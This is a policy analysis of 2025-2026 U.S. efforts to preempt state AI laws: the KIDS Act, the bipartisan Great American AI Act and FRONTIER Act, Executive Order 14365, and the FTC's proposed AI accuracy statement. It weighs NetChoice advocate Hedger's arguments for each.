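The White House's June offer to trade online safety laws for preemption included federal age verification, which made this reservation much more awkward. House Republicans had tried a similar pairing before. In December 2025, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against big technology companies, accused them of using a "toxic and toothless" version of the Kids Online Safety Act to win a permanent ban on state AI laws (Tech Oversight Project, 2025).

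The two chambers also disagree about what a child-safety law should contain. On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Leaders Celebrate House Passage of KIDS Act* (2026). The package combines 14 bills and covers AI chatbots as well as social media. Lilly, on behalf of NetChoice, predicted that it would face a "First Amendment reckoning in court." In Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), she and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, called the package "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" because the House had dropped the duty of care. NetChoice therefore opposes even the version that the two senators consider too weak, and a version that satisfied them would be worse for NetChoice.

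In theory, NetChoice could accept the trade and then challenge the child-safety half in court. If judges struck down only the age checks, its members would keep the preemption they wanted. But lawmakers know how often NetChoice sues, and they could write the law so that if a court strikes down one half, the other is void too.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the first bill in this debate to have sponsors from both parties and combine broad preemption with detailed federal duties. Obernolte had chaired the House task force, and Hedger's January 2025 article approvingly quoted his remark that it would be "foolish" to think one big bill could settle the matter. The draft was 269 pages long, but its central provisions would have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to return to the subject.

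The bar would have covered state laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model, meaning anything a developer does before deployment. States could still have regulated how people use AI and kept their general laws. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk and hire federally licensed auditors to check on them twice a year. Every frontier developer would have had to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to a center in the Commerce Department. DLA Piper notes that the audits most closely resemble those in Illinois.

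Hedger called the draft "a great start" in a statement for NetChoice. He praised the federal standard, a study of government censorship, education funding, and the choice to penalize people who misuse AI instead of imposing what he considers unfair liability on developers. But he wanted changes to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that he said "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records."

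The audits would have applied only to large frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Meta. Their worry about trade secrets is reasonable, since an outside auditor would see how they build and test their models. But audits also let a regulator check whether a company follows its own safety plan. Without them, regulators enforcing the federal standard would rely mostly on what developers say about themselves.

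The draft also fits poorly with Hedger's argument about small firms. It would have displaced the three state frontier laws, which don't apply to most start-ups. Colorado's new law can apply to start-ups, but it mostly concerns how people use AI, so most of it would probably have survived. The largest companies would have saved the most from preemption, but they would also have had to pay for the federal audits.

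### Opposition and the case for amending the draft

About 130 civil society groups opposed the draft, and the House Democratic Commission on AI did so within hours. One objection, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), was that it would replace minimum standards set by the states with a federal maximum. States could not have set stricter rules than Congress even if a new danger appeared.

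The draft's audit requirements were stricter than any the states had enacted. The objection is stronger for smaller models. The draft barred state rules on the development of any AI model, but its main safety duties applied only to frontier developers. If a state had restricted the data that a small company could use to train an image generator, for example, the draft could have displaced that rule without replacing it, a flaw it shared with the broader moratorium.

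A commentary from LawAI, Bullock's institute, argued for amending the draft instead of rejecting it. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption before he persuaded Trahan, so opponents who defeated the draft could not count on getting another chance soon. Trahan told reporters that she was open to changes but that "something needs to happen this year," according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

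On 23 July the sponsors introduced a rewritten version, the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the frontier rules but narrows the preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It still targets the three state frontier laws, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but it leaves alone state laws that protect minors or regulate the use of AI. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the draft, according to a release from Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, still wanted further changes, according to its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

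The new version only partly addresses Hedger's objections. Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would face one compliance audit a year instead of two. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This is not quite the new AI agency Hedger rejected in January 2025, but it goes far beyond existing law.

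### Where the bill stands after the midterms

On 19 November, while the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Trahan proposed floor preemption, which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal bill. The full text of the new version was not yet public at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

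A federal floor would address critics' fear of a ceiling, but Hedger would lose most of what he wants from preemption. If Congress required yearly audits and New York required quarterly ones, New York's rule would survive, and developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Companies would have a common minimum standard and somewhat less duplicate paperwork, but they might also face new lawsuits over which state laws count as more protective.

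Hedger called for a federal law in May 2025 and again in his July 2026 filing to the FTC, but the 119th Congress has only a month left. Unfinished bills will then lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January, in a House with a Democratic majority. According to Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but their legislation would have to survive a possible veto from President Trump. Londono sees this as an opening for a light federal law. Divided government could just as easily produce a stalemate, in which Democrats refuse to override strong state laws and the president refuses to sign a bill that keeps them.

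## The AI Action Plan, the executive orders and the limits of acting without Congress

Because Congress has not passed a statute, the Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws with grant money, lawsuits and instructions to agencies, all of which a president already controls. Hedger endorsed most of these efforts, but by July 2026 he was telling one of the agencies that it lacked the power to do what the president had asked.

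### What the Action Plan did about state laws

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate voted down the moratorium. The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies, so it could not displace any state law. The White House sought to influence state regulation mainly through funding, recommending that agencies awarding AI-related funds consider how strictly a state regulates AI and limit funding where the state's rules might undermine the funding's purpose. It also asked the FCC to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work. It added that the federal government should leave alone prudent state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation.

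In his statement for NetChoice that day, Hedger praised the plan's "focus on red tape reduction" and its "regulatory humility," and contrasted it with the Biden administration's attempt to "command and control" the industry. He did not mention state laws, and the rest of the press release concerns federal matters, such as energy rules and FTC investigations.

In his October filing to the White House science office, Hedger wrote that the AI Action Plan "correctly identifies the danger of a fractured, 50-state patchwork ..." and credited it with prioritizing a national framework. That goes further than the plan did. In it, the White House complained about "states with burdensome AI regulations," an objection to strict laws whether or not they differ from each other, and did not propose a federal statute to replace them. Hedger's reading fits the policy Trump adopted that December much better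 than it fits the July plan.

### A stopgap through NIST

The October filing also proposes a way to make state laws more alike without Congress. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and managing the risks of AI systems. Some state rules refer to it. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, gave companies that followed the framework an affirmative defense, meaning a legal argument that could defeat an enforcement action. If NIST revised the framework, the standard for that defense could change without a vote in Colorado, and the same would be true in any other state that had tied its law to the framework.

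The White House had already called for a revision of the framework in the Action Plan, mainly to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Hedger urged the science office to make sure the revision was under way before the next state legislative sessions. He thought a revised framework could "mitigate regulatory fragmentation" until Congress acted.

The idea is lawful and easy to carry out, but Hedger's examples suggest that it would achieve little. He took all three from a law firm's September 2024 article. One is an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about how state agencies buy and use AI. Another is California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which never took effect because Newsom vetoed it that same month. The third is the Colorado act, which the state has since replaced. NIST also could not change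 a reporting deadline or an audit requirement that a legislature had written into law, and a state that disliked the new version could stop referring to it.

### Executive Order 14365, instrument by instrument

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In it, he complains that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups," which is close to Hedger's argument. He also accuses states of forcing ideological bias into AI models and of regulating beyond their borders. The order gives several parts of the government tasks, most due by 11 March 2026, but does not declare any state law void.

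| Instrument | What Trump ordered | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | The Justice Department sues over state AI laws | Set up on 9 January 2026; joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April |
| List of burdensome state laws | The Commerce Department publishes it within 90 days | Still unpublished in late June |
| Broadband funding | Commerce denies some funds to states on the list | Guidance on those funds still pending at the end of September |
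| Federal disclosure standard | The FCC considers one within 90 days of the list's publication | Stalled in late June for want of the list |
| Deception policy | The FTC explains when its statute overrides state AI laws | Proposed on 1 July; still a proposal in late November |
| Legislation | White House advisers draft a preemption proposal | Framework sent to Congress on 20 March; no statute |

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, Jung reported in June for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF). Much of the remaining work has been held up because Commerce has not produced its list of burdensome state laws. Until it does, it cannot tell which states should lose broadband money, and the FCC's 90-day period does not begin.

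The order's largest source of leverage over states is broadband money. The money comes from a $42 billion federal program to extend internet access. About $21 billion remains after the administration steered states toward cheaper technologies. Trump wanted to bar states with listed AI laws from the part of the money available for purposes other than building networks. In March the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, postponed its guidance on which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

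In September NTIA set aside some of the money for another round of construction and put off decisions on other uses until it knew what the round would cost. Under the time limits in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), choosing locations, taking bids and approving plans could take up to 277 days, or until June 2027. In the same article, Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the new round could cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion. That would leave at least $11 billion for NTIA to withhold.

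But some Republican senators want states to have the money. Deb Fischer of Nebraska hopes to use some of it for farm technology, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that two Republicans were among the six senators who pressed Commerce for the overdue guidance on 30 September. Each month of delay also weakens the threat, because a state loses nothing by keeping its AI law while no state can spend the money.

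The order covers more than broadband grants. Trump told every agency to consider whether it could limit its discretionary grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or signed a binding agreement not to enforce such a law while the grant lasted. This resembles the Senate's 2025 moratorium, which also used federal money to get states to stop enforcing their laws, but Congress never approved the order's condition.

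Trump also told his advisers to exempt certain state laws from their legislative proposal, including those on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

The order's threat to withhold federal money does not seem to have discouraged state legislatures so far. States were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the privacy group EPIC counts around 1,400 AI bills introduced by July 2026, compared with just over 1,200 in all of 2025. Most of these will fail, as most did in 2025.

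Hedger welcomed the order the day Trump signed it. In NetChoice's press release, *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*, he called the federal government the appropriate regulator of interstate commerce "like AI tools" and looked forward to working with "the White House and Congress" on nationwide standards. The rest of the release overstates the order. NetChoice wrote that the order "would preempt overly burdensome state rules" and that it told the FCC to develop transparency rules. Trump only asked the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a standard, and only after Commerce published its list.

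### The Justice Department's case against Colorado

The task force's main result so far is *X.AI v. Weiser*, the suit over Colorado's 2024 act. In the executive order, Trump named two grounds for suing states, that their laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce and that existing federal regulations preempt them. The Justice Department used neither when it joined xAI in April 2026. Hedger wrote in the July filing for NetChoice that the department relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments. In its first court challenge to a state AI law, the administration did not make the interstate commerce argument at the center of Hedger's case.

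Hedger notes that the Justice Department did not make a preemption claim against Colorado's act, and suggests it would have done so if it had believed that federal law already overrode the act. That is a reasonable inference, but there may also be a procedural explanation. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join a private lawsuit over a denial of equal protection on grounds such as race or sex, but it has no similar provision for preemption.

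In the WLF commentary, Jung counts the case as the task force's first win, but Broadband Breakfast notes that Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on the suits. Jung also expects the department to have a harder time in cases it brings without a private company as plaintiff.

In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). This one focuses on the misuse of AI, not on state legislation.

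### The FTC's theory of deception

In July 2026, almost four months after Trump's deadline, the FTC proposed to use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, against AI companies that distort their models' answers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company might deceive its customers if it steered a model toward undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, and away from what users ask for or reasonably expect.

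The FTC then applied this idea to state law in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It warned that steering a model to comply with a state law could still be deceptive, and gave Colorado's "recently revised" act as an example. It also claimed implied preemption, concluding that a state law requiring a firm to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5 (quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*).

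Colorado was a poor example by then. Its new law uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as the standard for AI decisions, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC statement on AI bias lacks conviction* explains. Some observers had assumed the FTC would drop the statement once Colorado repealed the original act.

Under the proposal, a company could satisfy both the FTC and a state by telling users, prominently and persistently, that its model puts compliance with state law ahead of their expectations of accuracy, according to Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*. If such a notice is enough, a company can obey both laws at once, which removes the proposal's clearest ground for implied preemption. The FTC could still argue that a state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, but that would be harder to prove.

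### Hedger's legal reply

In the July filing for NetChoice, Hedger welcomes the proposal's reminder that Section 5 already covers deceptive uses of AI. He hopes this reminder will discourage states from passing redundant laws. He then explains why the FTC cannot override the laws that states have already passed.

His argument begins with the fact that the FTC proposed a policy statement, which describes how an agency intends to use its enforcement powers. The FTC invited comments on the statement but did not put it through formal rulemaking, so the final version would not bind courts, companies or even the commission itself.

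The FTC therefore has to rely on Section 5, which has no express preemption clause. Courts often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and Hedger expects them to give the FTC's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

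The FTC might then investigate a company for deception if it followed a state's law on AI outputs, but the state could still sue the company if it ignored that law.

Hedger also disputes that obeying a state law is deceptive. Deception under Section 5 depends on what a reasonable consumer expects, and he argues that people in a state with a public rule on AI outputs expect companies to follow it. This argument is more persuasive for well-known laws, and few loan applicants in Denver will have read Colorado's AI statute. Still, a court that accepted it would find no conflict between state and federal law, and therefore no basis for preemption.

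In his First Amendment objection, Hedger cites NetChoice's own Supreme Court case, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), for the principle that ranking and filtering expressive material are protected editorial choices. An FTC that judged companies' "ideological objectives" would be policing such choices, much as he accuses Colorado of doing. He warns the agency against becoming a "51st jurisdiction."

He also doubts that "accuracy" can serve as a general legal standard. He writes that there is a correct answer to which atoms form a water molecule, but not to how the universe began. He would limit enforcement to factual claims on which a consumer would reasonably rely.

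### What Hedger asked the FTC to do

Hedger wants the FTC's final statement to separate developers from deployers. Trump had asked about "AI models," but the FTC wrote about "AI companies," a term that covers both the lab that trains a model and the start-up that builds a customer service assistant on it. Under Hedger's version, the company that offers the product to the public would make any required disclosures to the public. The lab would only have to give technical documentation to the businesses that license its model, and neither firm would be responsible for choices the other made without its knowledge.

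The division makes practical sense because a lab cannot put a notice on a screen it does not control. But it also moves work from NetChoice's largest members to the small firms whose compliance costs Hedger worries about elsewhere. A start-up can only disclose what it knows, so if a lab steered the underlying model without documenting it, the start-up could unknowingly mislead its customers.

Hedger also asks for protection for safety measures. Under the draft, the FTC would excuse a model's unintentional errors but might treat a deliberate refusal to help with a cyberattack as undisclosed steering, so a company could face more legal risk for the refusal than for an error. The draft already makes an exception for cybersecurity, and Hedger would widen it to all good-faith efforts to prevent harm. A weakness of this proposal is that "good faith" is a fairly subjective test, and his filing objects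 to subjective standards.

Until Congress acts, Hedger wants safe harbors, or guarantees against FTC enforcement, for companies that comply with state laws in good faith. A company would qualify by pointing to an actual state requirement and telling users about it when they open the product. He also asks for public lists of conflicting state laws, drawn up with the Justice Department's task force, and a promise not to punish past conduct. If the FTC agreed to these requests, companies could keep obeying state laws without fear of FTC enforcement, and the statement would do almost nothing to displace those laws.

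Hedger mainly asks the FTC to report to Congress under Section 6(f) of the FTC Act, which lets the commission recommend legislation. The FTC would identify state requirements that conflict, document what they cost developers, and propose a federal standard with an express preemption clause. This could be the most useful part of the filing, because the industry's cost figures are mostly forecasts and opinion surveys, while the FTC can order companies to submit special reports. A thorough study might strengthen Hedger's case or show that the burden is smaller than he believes.

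### How close Hedger comes to EPIC

Like Hedger, EPIC told the FTC that only Congress could preempt state AI laws and that complying with one is not deceptive. EPIC went further and argued that a company that breaks such a law is more likely to deceive its customers than one that follows it.

EPIC wants the FTC to withdraw the statement and Congress to learn from the states' experience, while Hedger wants a narrower statement and wants Congress to preempt state laws. EPIC also defends those laws on their merits. It points out that most of the bills cover limited uses of AI, and that California remains home to most of the country's technology and AI companies despite having some of the most AI laws. California's example shows that strict laws have not driven the industry out, but it doesn't show how much faster companies might have grown without them.

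The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed comments jointly with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia. These officials could sue a company that relied on the FTC's statement. The group includes California, Colorado, Illinois and New York, whose laws are at the center of the dispute.

### The 2026 security order

Hedger also worries about how a later president might use executive power. Shortly before the Great American AI Act appeared in June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. In a statement for NetChoice, Hedger said he expected the reviews to be "light-touch" under Trump. But he feared that without further safeguards or a law from Congress they would "not remain voluntary" under later presidents,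 and recalled that earlier administrations had pressured social media companies.

He had made this complaint in the October filing about commitments AI companies gave the Biden administration in 2023. He wrote that calling them voluntary ignored the government's "enormous leverage" over the firms. The commitments were also meant to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, but they did not specify whose regulations, and he saw this as an invitation for states to regulate.

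The worry is plausible, because a lab that wants federal contracts or faces an antitrust case may find it hard to refuse a review, even if no law requires one. But Hedger's preferred solution, a federal AI statute, could make reviews mandatory sooner. The Great American AI Act would have required large developers to submit to outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing. Congress could instead pass a law that keeps reviews voluntary and forbids agencies to punish companies that decline. Unlike Trump's order, that law would bind the next president.
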